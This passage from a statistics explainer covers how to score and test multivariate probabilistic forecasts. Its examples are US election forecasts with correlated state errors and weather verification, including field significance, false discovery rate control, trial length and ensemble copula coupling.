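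A large error is much easier to detect. In a test based on solar power, with 9,864 variables, 30 occasions and 100 scenarios, removing every correlation from the forecast reduced a simulated operator's profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores detected this every time. Adding a small constant to every variable reduced profit more, by 5.1%, but the energy score detected it only 19% of the time and the variogram score 5% of the time. The average CRPS detected the added constant every time and the missing correlations 5% of the time.

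Pinson and Tastu were therefore right that the energy score changes little in percentage terms, but wrong to infer from this that it can hardly detect errors in dependence. It can detect large errors in correlation when there are a few components, thousands of scenarios and hundreds of occasions. With many components and few occasions, both it and the variogram score will probably miss subtle errors.

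### Newer scores and tests

Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, propose the conditional CRPS, which scores a chain of forecasts for one variable at a time. For two variables, it is

CRPS of the forecast for Y₁ + CRPS of the forecast for Y₂ given the observed Y₁.

For Clara and Anna, both terms are Brier scores. Each expects 0.25 on the first event. On the second, Clara expects 0.16 and Anna 0.25, for totals of 0.41 and 0.50. Like the joint log score, this method rewards a forecaster for knowing how to update after the first result, but it limits the penalty for a confident mistake unless the forecast gave the observed condition zero probability. The total can depend on the order of the variables, whereas the joint log score does not.

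With a full chain, the conditional CRPS is strictly proper if the joint distribution is either discrete or continuous. This guarantee doesn't usually cover daily rainfall, which tends to be a mixture of the two, with a positive chance of exactly zero. Evaluators may leave out the first, unconditional term and score each variable given the other, but then a wrong forecast can get a perfect score. For example, if two fair coins always match, a forecaster who knows they match but gives each a 0.9 probability of heads gets a perfect score on both conditional forecasts.

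The method needs conditional distributions, which are easy to calculate for normal distributions and several other families but hard to estimate from a few scenarios. Roordink and Hess report that their score rises more than the energy or log score when the correlation is wrong. They compare the sizes of the increases, not the power of a test, so their result has the same weakness as Pinson and Tastu's.

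A smaller percentage gap doesn't by itself show that a score is less sensitive, but the two are still confused. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) compares models with identical marginal forecasts and different dependence. It finds smaller gaps in the energy score than in other scores, and suggests that the energy score may be less sensitive. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, rearranged weather scenarios to restore the dependence that statistical corrections can destroy. In tests on wind speed and on temperature across several places, the energy score improved by only 1.08–2.02% and the variogram score by 5.45–7.97%, but all these improvements were statistically significant.

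Another way to test how much a score responds to dependence is to break the dependence deliberately and see how the score changes. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) shuffles the scenario values separately at each weather station, which preserves every marginal forecast but removes the correlation between stations. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* instead gives each forecast a correlation matrix from a different forecast. If the scores don't get worse, the model has learned at most a typical pattern of correlation, not how that pattern changes from one occasion to the next.

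### Choosing a score

For a few yes-or-no events, an evaluator can ask for the probability of every combination of outcomes and use the joint log score, or the squared error over the combinations if an occasional zero probability shouldn't ruin the whole score. For dozens of events, when forecasters provide only scenarios, the energy score is a better choice. Brier scores for single events, and for whether two events will have different outcomes, can then show where a forecast went wrong. If only the number of events that happen matters, the CRPS of the total is enough.

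Counts, such as hospital admissions in different cities, are often skewed, and the largest cities can dominate the distances in the energy score. Taking the square root of every count reduces this problem, and the score remains strictly proper because each square root corresponds to only one count. The variogram score with p = 0.5 is a sensible addition, given Scheuerer and Hamill's results with Poisson data. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is less suitable because a mean and a covariance describe small, skewed counts poorly.

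For continuous vectors, the joint log score is usually the most powerful if forecasters can supply a density and a few extreme outcomes won't dominate the average. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is a reasonable substitute if the distributions are close to normal and there are many more scenarios than components. Otherwise, the energy score on rescaled components can be the main score, supplemented by the variogram score and a score on some practical quantity, such as total power output.

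The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, because different scores can rank forecasters differently. A simulation can show whether the planned test is large enough. The evaluator treats one plausible forecast as the truth, generates outcomes from it, and counts how often the score ranks it above a rival with the kind of error that matters. Each simulated test should have as many occasions as the real one will.

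## What election forecasts show about judging a few large shared errors

Every four years, a US presidential election produces 51 results at once, one for each state and one for the District of Columbia. Most of the uncertainty in close states comes from a few errors that the states share, so an evaluator learns much less from each election than from 51 independent results.

### Building a state forecast

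Forecasters usually start with an average of each state's polls, often adjusted for past elections and the economy. They then treat the error in that average as a sum:

actual margin = expected margin + national error + regional error + local error.

A forecast's error in a state combines a national error shared by every state, a regional error shared with neighbouring states, and a local error specific to that state. National errors arise when pollsters everywhere miss the same kind of voter, or when opinion shifts after the last polls. *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that a key difference between forecasts is how much they allow for each of these. Polls moved about 9 points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign but only about 3 in 1988.

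Suppose the national error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the regional and state errors have standard deviations of 2 points each. The total error in a state then has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a candidate who leads by 2 has a 69% chance of winning it. The total errors in two states have a correlation of 0.76 if the states are in the same region and 0.53 if they are not. To get a national probability, the forecaster draws all the errors at random, adds up the electoral votes and repeats this tens of thousands of times.

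Vote shares in different states can shift by nearly the same amount from one election to the next. According to *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020), another post on Gelman's blog, adding two percentage points to Hillary Clinton's 2016 vote in every state would have predicted the 2020 results about as well as all the poll analysis did.

A simpler version, the one-factor model, has only one shared error. Let S and all the eᵢ be independent standard normal variables, and let

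Zᵢ = √ρ S + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ.

The party wins state i if Zᵢ is above a threshold, which the forecaster sets to give that state the right probability. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between errors in the vote. The correlation between wins is lower. With even odds and ρ = 0.8, it is 0.59, so fifty states have an effective sample size of 1.7 for measuring how often a forecaster picks the winner.

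### Nate Silver's 51 correct calls

In 2012 Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, picked the winner in every state and the District of Columbia. Branwen (2012), in *Was Nate Silver the most accurate 2012 election pundit*, describes the acclaim that followed and compares Silver with other forecasters and with a repeat of the 2008 results. Repeating the 2008 map would have called 49 of the 51 correctly, because only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides.

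The Brier scores also show how few states were in doubt. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Feeding Karl Rove a bug* reports scores of 0.0076 for the Consortium's own forecast, 0.0091 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.0099 for the political scientist Simon Jackman. Over 51 contests, FiveThirtyEight's squared errors add up to only 0.46, less than the 0.50 from forecasting two contests at 50%. The gap between FiveThirtyEight and Princeton adds up to 0.08, which a forecaster could close by raising the probability for the eventual winner of one toss-up state from 50% to 58%.

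Shared errors also make perfect records more common. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the same candidate a 70% chance in each of ten states. The one-factor model gives these chances for the number of states that the candidate wins:

| States won | Independent states | Latent correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3% | 43% |
| Nine | 12% | 10% |
| Six to eight | 70% | 16% |
| Five or fewer | 15% | 30% |

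If the states are independent, ten correct calls are a remarkable success. With a latent correlation of 0.8, they are the most likely result.

The same table shows why a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated in most single elections. The share of states won falls between 60% and 80% in only 16% of elections. The forecaster looks too cautious in slightly more than half of elections and overconfident in 30%. The probabilities are correct throughout, and the share settles at 70% over many elections.

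The effect is weaker if each candidate is the favourite in five of the states. A national swing then makes some of the forecaster's calls right and others wrong, so the hit rate varies less. But in 2012, Barack Obama was the favourite in most of the contested states.

### 2016: similar state forecasts, different national ones

In 2016 almost every forecaster expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump, but their confidence varied widely. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists their final probabilities, which give the national Brier scores below. The last column averages the Brier scores for individual states.

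| Forecaster | Chance of a Trump win | National Brier score | Average state Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | 0.066 |
| PredictWise | 11% | 0.79 | 0.076 |
| Slate | 10% | 0.81 | 0.076 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 0.85 | 0.080 |
| Huffington Post | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.090 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.98 | 0.077 |

Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium forecast the individual states about as well as PredictWise and Slate did, and it picked the winner in 46 states, one more than FiveThirtyEight. But it gave Trump only a 1% chance of winning the presidency, because it assumed that the state polls were unlikely to miss by much in the same direction. Wang later wrote that he had misjudged the size of the correlated error "by a factor of five".

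If the shared error is normal and nothing else is uncertain, a 99% chance of winning means the candidate's lead is 2.33 times the error's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is five times as large and the lead is the same, the chance falls to 68%, close to the 71% that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton.

Correlation between states can greatly change a candidate's overall chance of winning, even when the chance in each state stays the same. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance in each of nine equal states and needs to win five. The candidate's overall chance is 98% if the states are independent and 82% if the latent correlation between them is 0.8.

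The forecasts differed in more than correlation. Votamatic (2016), the political scientist Drew Linzer's site, argues that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it trusted the polls less, not because it read them as more favourable to him. Trusting the polls less also moves the probabilities for individual states closer to 50%. The Huffington Post gave Clinton near-certain odds in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, so it did badly on the states as well.

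Crowds were slightly less wrong than some of the models. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) gives final national Brier scores of 0.56 for Good Judgment Open, which combines amateurs' forecasts, and 0.61 for the prediction market Hypermind. It attributes the models' failure to overconfidence rather than a bias towards Clinton, partly because the Huffington Post did well in Arizona and Iowa, which Trump won. That is weak evidence, because a forecast based on polls biased towards Clinton could still pick Trump and score well in states where he led the polls. A single national error can't show whether a forecaster was biased or had underestimated how wrong the polls could be.

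### The 2020 dispute over FiveThirtyEight's correlations

Before the 2020 election, FiveThirtyEight published 40,000 simulated maps. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman (2020) used them to work out what FiveThirtyEight's model implied about pairs of states. He had helped build a competing model for *The Economist*.

Some of the results were odd. Trump had an 80% chance in Alaska if he lost New Jersey but only 58% if he won it, even though winning New Jersey would have been a huge upset. Winning New Jersey raised his chance in Pennsylvania from 13% to 39%, which Gelman thought much too low for a neighbouring swing state. Trump's vote shares in Washington state and Mississippi had a correlation of −0.42, so a win in Washington reduced his chance in Mississippi from 90% to 31%. The correlation of 0.81 between Pennsylvania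 and Wisconsin looked more sensible.

Gelman objected that correlations in a forecast should describe its errors, not how similar the states are. Mississippi is very different from Washington, but a nationwide polling failure or a late swing would probably move both in the same direction. He also suggested why the model gave long shots surprisingly high chances, such as 2% for Joe Biden in Alabama. If errors in different states cancel out, a forecaster who wants a realistic amount of national uncertainty has to make each state's error larger.

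Silver replied that the correlations were based on microdata and that the critics had misunderstood the method. He called their examples "more debatable than wrong" and thought the model's approach was "directionally" right. A commenter on the post defended the model, arguing that a massive upset in one state is more likely to have a local cause than a national one. Gelman accepted that polling errors could go in opposite directions in different states, as they had in 2016, but still didn't think a Trump win in New Jersey should lower his chances in Alaska.

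Gelman's argument is convincing for Alaska and Mississippi, but the election couldn't settle the dispute. Trump lost New Jersey and Washington, as both sides had expected, so nobody learned what would have happened elsewhere if he had won them. Critics can question whether such conditional forecasts are plausible long before there have been enough elections to test them. Gelman's team had changed its model that August, after Silver and others said it gave Biden too high a chance of winning the popular vote.

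In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman explains that his model also relied more than FiveThirtyEight's on national polls and on the states' relative positions in earlier elections. It therefore gave Trump more than a 99% chance in South Dakota, even with only one usable poll there, while FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance.

Scoring states separately can penalise a forecaster repeatedly for one error. *The Economist*'s model leaned towards Biden in Florida and North Carolina, but Trump won both. *Scoring 2020 U.S. presidential election predictions* gives the model log scores (base 2) of −2.22 for Florida and −1.60 for North Carolina, which add up to −3.82. A commenter on the post recommends scoring the probability of the exact combination of results instead. With a latent correlation of 0.8, the same state probabilities give Trump an 18% chance of winning both, for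 a joint log score of about −2.5.

### The sweep of seven swing states in 2024

The 2024 election had seven main swing states: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Kamala Harris won just over half of the 80,000 simulations in Nate Silver's last forecast (Liu, 2024, *Nate Silver's final forecast*). On election night, Morris (2024) pointed out in *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away* that the final polling averages were within 2 points in all seven states. The polls had overestimated Biden by about 4 points in 2020. A repeat of that error would give Trump all seven states, and he did win them all.

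If each state has even odds and the states are independent, the chance that Trump wins all seven is 1/128, or 0.8%. In the one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.8, his chance of winning a state, given the shared error S, is Φ(2S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The states are independent once S is known, so his chance of winning all seven is the average of Φ(2S)⁷ over all values of S, which is 0.26.

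With a latent correlation of 0.5, the chance that Trump wins all seven states is exactly 1/8. The shared error and the seven local errors then have the same distribution, and Trump wins every state only if the shared error is the largest of eight numbers drawn from it. By the same argument, every number of wins from zero to seven is equally likely.

| Split of the seven states | Independent | Latent correlation of 0.5 | Latent correlation of 0.8 |
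|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0, either way | 2% | 25% | 52% |
| 6–1, either way | 11% | 25% | 19% |
| 5–2, either way | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| 4–3, either way | 55% | 25% | 14% |

All three forecasts give each state a 50% chance, so each has a Brier score of 0.25. Their joint log scores for the Trump sweep are −4.85 for independence, −2.08 for a latent correlation of 0.5 and −1.35 for 0.8. The sweep is 33 times as likely with a correlation of 0.8 as with independence, but only about twice as likely as with a correlation of 0.5.

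A forecaster takes a risk by assuming a strong correlation. If the states had split 4–3, the forecast with a correlation of 0.8 would have scored 1.39 worse than the independent one. If the states were independent, the correlated forecast would score 0.90 worse on average.

Before the election, Silver had published numbers similar to those implied by a correlation of 0.8, so his numbers could not have been chosen to fit the sweep. In *The 128 paths to the White House*, he reported that the most common combination of winners in the seven states came up in 15,273 of 70,000 simulations, or 22%, while some combinations came up only twice. With independent states and even odds, each would have come up about 547 times. In Silver's final simulations, a Trump sweep was the most common result at 20%, followed by a Harris sweep at 14%.

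538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) found that polls missed by an average of 2.2 points in the swing states counted by then. State polls had their lowest average error in at least 25 years, but they mostly missed in the same direction. A small error shared across close states can change the result in all of them.

Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) found similar links between states when they combined prediction market prices with polls and economic data for 2024. They found that two factors explained most of the movement in voters' preferences across the states, and that ignoring the correlations could change a candidate's forecast chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

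### Would it take decades to tell forecasters apart?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that there have been too few elections to show which forecasters are good. They treat each election as one cluster of correlated results, so adding more states can't remove the uncertainty caused by having few elections.

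The first calculation uses only national winners and makes the generous assumptions that elections are independent and each forecaster's skill never changes. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, it takes 2,236 years.

Probabilities help when the rival is very bad. Suppose the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, and one forecaster always says so. The Brier score takes this long to give that forecaster a 95% chance of being ahead of a rival who always states a lower probability:

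| Rival's probability | Years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

Grimmer and his co-authors then use state results. They treat FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, draw thousands of years of elections from its simulated maps, and count how many years it takes to show that this model beats a rival whose forecasts never change. With state Brier scores, it takes 56 years against FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, 84 against *The Economist* and 88 against the betting market PredictIt. With errors in the predicted number of electoral votes, it takes at least 116 years against every rival, and sometimes thousands.

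These simulations use the same FiveThirtyEight maps that Gelman criticised. If he was right that the correlations between states were too low, real state results probably carry less information than the simulated ones, and the comparisons could take even longer.

The paper also compares forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as the economy. From 2008 to 2020, their average errors in the national vote were almost equal, at 0.9 and 1.0 points. The polls did better in the first two elections and the fundamentals in the last two.

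Large errors show up much sooner than small ones. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump's 2016 victory a probability 29 times as high as Princeton did, so that single election strongly favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast, and Princeton's Sam Wang admitted his error within weeks. The same result favours FiveThirtyEight over PredictWise by less than 3 to 1. Grimmer and colleagues find a similar pattern: a rival who always says 50% takes decades to fall behind, while one who always says 85% takes millennia.

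A joint score can also reveal some mistakes about correlation that separate state scores can't. In the seven-state example, suppose the true latent correlation is 0.8. The expected gap in joint log score between the correct forecast and one that treats the states as independent reaches 1.96 times its standard error after about 6 elections, or 24 years. If the other forecast instead assumes a correlation of 0.5, reaching that threshold would take about 46 elections, or 184 years.

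Evaluators can learn more from vote margins than from winners. Once they subtract the national error from the fifty state margins, they can see how well a forecaster predicted the states' relative positions. One election can provide a lot of evidence about this skill, but only one example of a national error.

Adding other kinds of elections would enlarge the sample, but Grimmer and his co-authors doubt that this helps much, because success at forecasting congressional races may not carry over to presidential ones. They are right that nobody can yet rank the leading presidential forecasters with confidence. Still, some forecasts are less credible than others because they rest on assumptions about shared errors that evaluators can already reject.

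### Grading the 2024 forecasts

Forecasters often update their probabilities every day, so evaluators sometimes average the daily Brier scores. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that this can reward a flawed model. Suppose a model raises a party's chances too much after its convention, then predictably reverses a few weeks later. If the party wins, the overestimate improves the model's average score, even though it was a mistake at the time.

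They instead test whether someone who believed a model's probabilities could have made money betting on a prediction market. They cover three models and contracts on the presidency, the popular vote, fifteen states, eleven Senate races and thirteen House races. No model beat the market on who would win the presidency, but some clearly beat it in less prominent races.

This removes the reward for predictable reversals but doesn't make the races independent. A model that was more favourable to Republicans than the market in most races could make money on many of them because of one national polling error. Profits on 41 contracts are therefore much weaker evidence than 41 independent successes.

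Split Ticket (2024) reports that its own model beat every other quantitative model covering both Congress and the presidency on a new measure called the Bucket Score, though three groups of expert raters did better. Its Brier scores were above the industry average for the House, the Senate and the presidency, but those contests were all on the same day.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls missed in the other direction. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that late national polls showed the Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the House vote, but the party was on course to win by about 14. He mainly blames the pollsters' assumptions about who would vote.

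The Democrats won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in those races and found that every poll that missed by more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats. The average error ranged from 2.10 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, though Emerson polled only four of the six races.

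Forecasters had warned that control of the Senate depended on a shared error. In *The 3-Point Problem in Nate Silver's 16 October Senate Midterms Forecast*, Whaley (2026) calculated that a 3-point shift towards the Republicans would leave the Democrats with 50 seats, one short of a majority, instead of the expected 52. For the same six states, Silver's forecast gave the Democrats chances of 74% in Ohio, 72% in Maine, 71% in Texas, 63% in Alaska, 58% in Iowa and 51% in Kansas. If the races were independent, the Democrats would have a 7% chance of winning all six. In the one-factor model, the chance is 26% with a latent correlation of 0.5 and 39% with 0.8.

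On election day, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted a similar warning from G. Elliott Morris, whose site FiftyPlusOne publishes forecasts. He expected the Democrats to win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the previous two midterms, and 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential elections; the Democrats won 56.

Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, then graded his own forecasts against those of his competitors. These are some of the final probabilities of Democratic control, with Brier scores:

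| Forecaster or market | House | House Brier score | Senate | Senate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

FiftyPlusOne's House score is about a tenth of Polymarket's, but the result was only 1.04 times as likely under its forecast as under Polymarket's. The Senate result was also 1.04 times as likely under the forecast from Silver Bulletin, Silver's current site, as under FiftyPlusOne's. Because the Democrats won both chambers, whoever gave them the highest probability was bound to score best, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten all the others.

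Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne's forecast for control of each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August. But each day's forecasts were scored against the same two outcomes, and the same national swing affected both. FiftyPlusOne had been more optimistic about the Democrats throughout.

The *New York Times* compared forecasts for individual races. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that Morris's own site had the best record over the whole campaign, while prediction markets did better on individual races in the final days. *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that forecasts and polls had become stale by then.

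Individual races provide more evidence than control of two chambers, especially about which candidates did better or worse than their party. But if FiftyPlusOne also gave the Democrats better chances than the markets did in most races, a 5-point national polling miss would have helped it in most of them. Morris himself writes that very small differences in modelling could have put any of the forecasters first in the House.

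## What weather verification has learned about correlated errors

A weather service can check its forecasts at thousands of places every day, so it collects scores far faster than election forecasters do. But predicting one storm in the wrong place can cause errors across a whole region, and a single spell of hard-to-predict weather can cause errors for days. Meteorologists have spent more than forty years working out how much evidence such scores provide.

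### Many grid points, few independent tests

Weather models divide the world into a grid and forecast the weather at each point. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, examined how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tests changes to its model. His main score is the error in the forecast height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. A map of this height shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather.

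One grid used for scoring weather forecasts has more than 4,000 points north of 20°N. In five-day forecasts, the errors form continuous patches at least 1,000 km across because the forecast misplaces a whole high- or low-pressure system. Only about 170 patches of that size would fit into the region, and neighbouring patches also affect each other.

Errors also persist from one forecast to the next. Geer reduces each forecast to one number for the whole hemisphere, which avoids counting grid points as separate evidence. These numbers still have a correlation of 0.76 for forecasts made 12 hours apart and 0.6 for those made a day apart. When he subtracts one model version's scores from another's, the correlations fall to 0.15 and 0.07, since both versions forecast the same weather badly.

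### Testing a whole map at once

Climate researchers often run a separate significance test at every grid point. If there is no real effect at any of 1,000 points, tests at the 5% level will give about 50 false alarms. Because neighbouring points are correlated, the false alarms tend to form patches that look like real weather patterns.

In 1983 Robert Livezey and Wilbur Chen proposed testing the map as a whole. Their method counts the significant points and estimates how often chance alone would produce as many. If chance would rarely do so, the map has field significance. *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses*, by Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey, describes the method as hugely popular in climatology.

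If the 1,000 tests were independent, a little over 60 significant points would be enough for the map as a whole to be significant. If they carry only as much information as 30 independent tests, chance produces four or more significant results out of 30 about 6% of the time, so the threshold rises to five out of 30, or about 170 of the 1,000 points.

An analyst can also find the threshold by simulation. Livezey and Chen's example correlated an index of the El Niño cycle with the height of a pressure surface over 29 years. The analyst keeps the real pressure maps, replaces the index with random numbers, counts the points where the correlation is significant, and repeats this many times. Because each map stays intact, the simulation includes the spatial correlation without the analyst having to estimate it.

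A field significance test can show that the results across a map are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't identify which points have a real effect.

### Resampling whole days

Comparing two rain forecasts raises a further difficulty. Many rain scores use total counts of hits, misses and false alarms, and have no simple standard error. In 1999 Thomas Hamill proposed a resampling test for such scores that keeps each day's results together:

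1. For each day, count the hits, misses and false alarms of both models over all the gauges.
2. Toss a coin for each day. If it lands heads, swap the two models' counts for that day.
3. Add up the counts over all days, compute both scores and record the difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and see how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If the models are equally good, swapping their labels shouldn't matter. The test's swaps resemble the random sign changes of the wild bootstrap, with each day as a cluster.

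Swapping the labels separately at each gauge would treat every gauge as independent evidence. Suppose 100 gauges report for 30 days, and the score differences at any two gauges on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 20.8, so the 3,000 results carry as much information as 144 independent ones. Adding more gauges could not raise that number above 150.

Hamill's test needs the differences to be roughly independent from one day to the next. If a weather system typically affects three days, the analyst can swap blocks of several days instead, though this leaves fewer blocks.

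### Correlation from one day to the next

In 2010 Daniel Wilks studied how day-to-day correlation affects the Brier score of a rain forecast and the Brier skill score, which is the percentage improvement over always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain. The usual confidence intervals were too narrow for both scores, though less so for the skill score.

The problem was worse for rarer events and for more accurate forecasts. Accuracy makes it worse because an accurate forecast persists when the weather does. A perfect forecast of a week-long wet spell, for example, predicts rain every day that week. Wilks derived corrections to the effective sample size for both scores.

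Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, demonstrate the effect with the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They scored 128 successive forecasts by log score and averaged the scores in groups of 16. The averages had a variance of 0.15, but only 0.05 when they shuffled the scores first. Sixteen successive forecasts were therefore worth about five independent ones. This estimate is rough because each variance comes from only eight averages, but the formula for first-order serial correlation gives a similar answer of about six.

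Correlation in the weather is a poor guide to correlation in the scores. Suppose each day's temperature equals a fixed fraction of the previous day's plus a random shock. Temperatures are correlated, but a forecaster who knows the rule misses only the shock, which is independent from day to day, so the scores are uncorrelated. The opposite happens in the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation. Its successive values have no linear correlation, but the forecast scores are correlated because some states are harder to predict from than others. An evaluator should therefore test the scores themselves for correlation, which is easy to do by shuffling them.

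### Controlling false discoveries on a map

Ventura and colleagues suggested a remedy for the main weakness of field significance. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the points that an analyst declares significant. The procedure, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, takes three steps:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
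2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/n, where q is the false discovery rate that the analyst will accept.
3. Declare that point and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Ventura and colleagues apply it to trends in winter storm activity from 1949 to 1999 at 3,024 points in the northern hemisphere. The map easily has field significance, but the number of significant points depends on the rule:

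| Rule | p-value needed | Significant points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% tests | 0.05 | 941 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | about 0.006 | 338 |
| Bonferroni (5% divided by the number of tests) | about 0.00002 | 19 |

If no trend existed anywhere, the separate tests would still flag about 151 points on average. The Bonferroni rule limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real effects. With the middle rule, fewer than about 17 of the 338 points should be false alarms on average.

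The original proof that the simple procedure limits the false discovery rate assumes independent tests, but tests at neighbouring grid points are correlated. Ventura and colleagues therefore simulated data with realistic spatial correlation, and the procedure still kept the rate below its limit. A version that makes no assumption about dependence also kept the rate below the limit, but it detected few of the real effects.

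In 2016, most researchers were still testing each grid point separately for statistical significance. Wilks (2016) titled his paper *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints* after the usual description of the resulting maps, and argues that reviewers and editors should reject the practice. He recommends controlling the false discovery rate, which he says has "only modest sensitivity" to spatial correlation.

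But the limit applies to the average over many maps, and correlation can make single maps much worse. In the extreme case, no point has a real effect and every point has the same p-value. With q at 5%, the procedure then finds nothing on 19 maps out of 20 and marks every point on the twentieth as significant. The false discovery rate is still exactly 5%, but for someone who has only the twentieth map, every finding is false.

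### How long a trial must run

ECMWF improves its forecasts mostly through many small changes, each worth perhaps half a percent. Geer wanted to know how long a trial must run to detect one. He removed one of seven similar satellite instruments from the model's input data and measured the effect on 1,885 forecasts, made twice a day from January 2011 to July 2013. The removal raised the average five-day error in the northern hemisphere by 0.18 m, or about 0.5%. The change in error on a single forecast had a standard deviation of 1.76 m, almost ten times the average increase.

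He also ran a version that was scientifically identical to the original but had tiny numerical differences, as if the same program had run on a different number of processors. Chaos amplifies such differences until the forecasts visibly diverge. Since neither version is better, any statistically significant difference between their scores is a false alarm.

Geer then split the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, each about a month long. An ordinary t-test detected the loss of the satellite instrument in only five blocks, and found a significant effect of the meaningless numerical change in three. A single month of data would hardly have been enough to tell the two kinds of change apart.

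Serial correlation was part of the problem. The score differences had serial correlations of 0.15 and 0.07, which make the long-run variance 1 + 2(0.15 + 0.07) = 1.44 times the ordinary variance, so margins of error should be about 20% wider. Geer prefers an estimate of 22%, which the identical-model experiment supports. He advises against re-estimating the correction in each trial, because even 360 forecasts are too few to estimate it reliably.

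Making forecasts less often would reduce the correlation but lengthen the trial. These are his figures for detecting a change of 0.5% five days ahead:

| Time between forecasts | Forecasts needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 424 | 212 |
| 24 hours | 327 | 327 |
| 48 hours | 286 | 572 |

Correlated forecasts are therefore still useful, as long as the analyst accounts for the correlation. Detecting a change of 0.2% would take about 3,000 forecasts, or roughly four years at two a day. These numbers depend on the model. In later tests at a higher resolution, the standard deviation of the differences almost doubled, so detecting a given difference in metres would take nearly four times as many forecasts.

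A trial also produces scores for many variables, heights and lead times, and researchers may be tempted to pick out the good ones. Geer found that most of these scores are largely redundant. Outside the tropics and the stratosphere, he counted only about four independent results per trial: one for the middle of the forecast period and one for the end, in each hemisphere. A run of good scores from day 4 to day 7 may therefore be a single piece of luck. Even with four results per trial, a centre that tries three useless changes has twelve chances of a false alarm and a 46% probability of at least one.

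### How forecasters make joint weather forecasts

The methods described so far protect an evaluator from overconfidence about average scores. Weather services also need to forecast how weather will affect several places at once, for example to estimate the chance that a river basin will flood.

Weather services usually represent the dependence between places with an ensemble. A service runs its model perhaps 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, sometimes also varying the model's physics. Each run, or member, is a complete scenario for the whole map. If a front crosses one valley in a member, the same front crosses the next, so the dependence between places comes from the physics and forecasters don't have to specify it.

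Raw ensembles tend to be biased and too narrow, so forecasters correct them statistically, often one place at a time. This can improve every marginal forecast and ruin the joint one. Suppose three members forecast these amounts of rain, in millimetres, at two gauges:

| Member | Raw forecast, gauge A | Raw forecast, gauge B | Corrected and reordered, A | Corrected and reordered, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
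| 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 20 |

The correction produces the values 3, 6 and 12 for gauge A and 5, 10 and 20 for gauge B, but it doesn't determine how to pair them. Ensemble copula coupling pairs them by restoring the order of the raw ensemble. Member 3 was the wettest at both gauges, so it gets 12 at A and 20 at B.

The total over both gauges is then 16, 8 or 32 mm. If 30 mm causes a flood, the forecast chance of a flood is 1/3. Random pairing would put the two largest values together only a third of the time, so the chance would drop to 1/9. The scores for single gauges would be the same either way.

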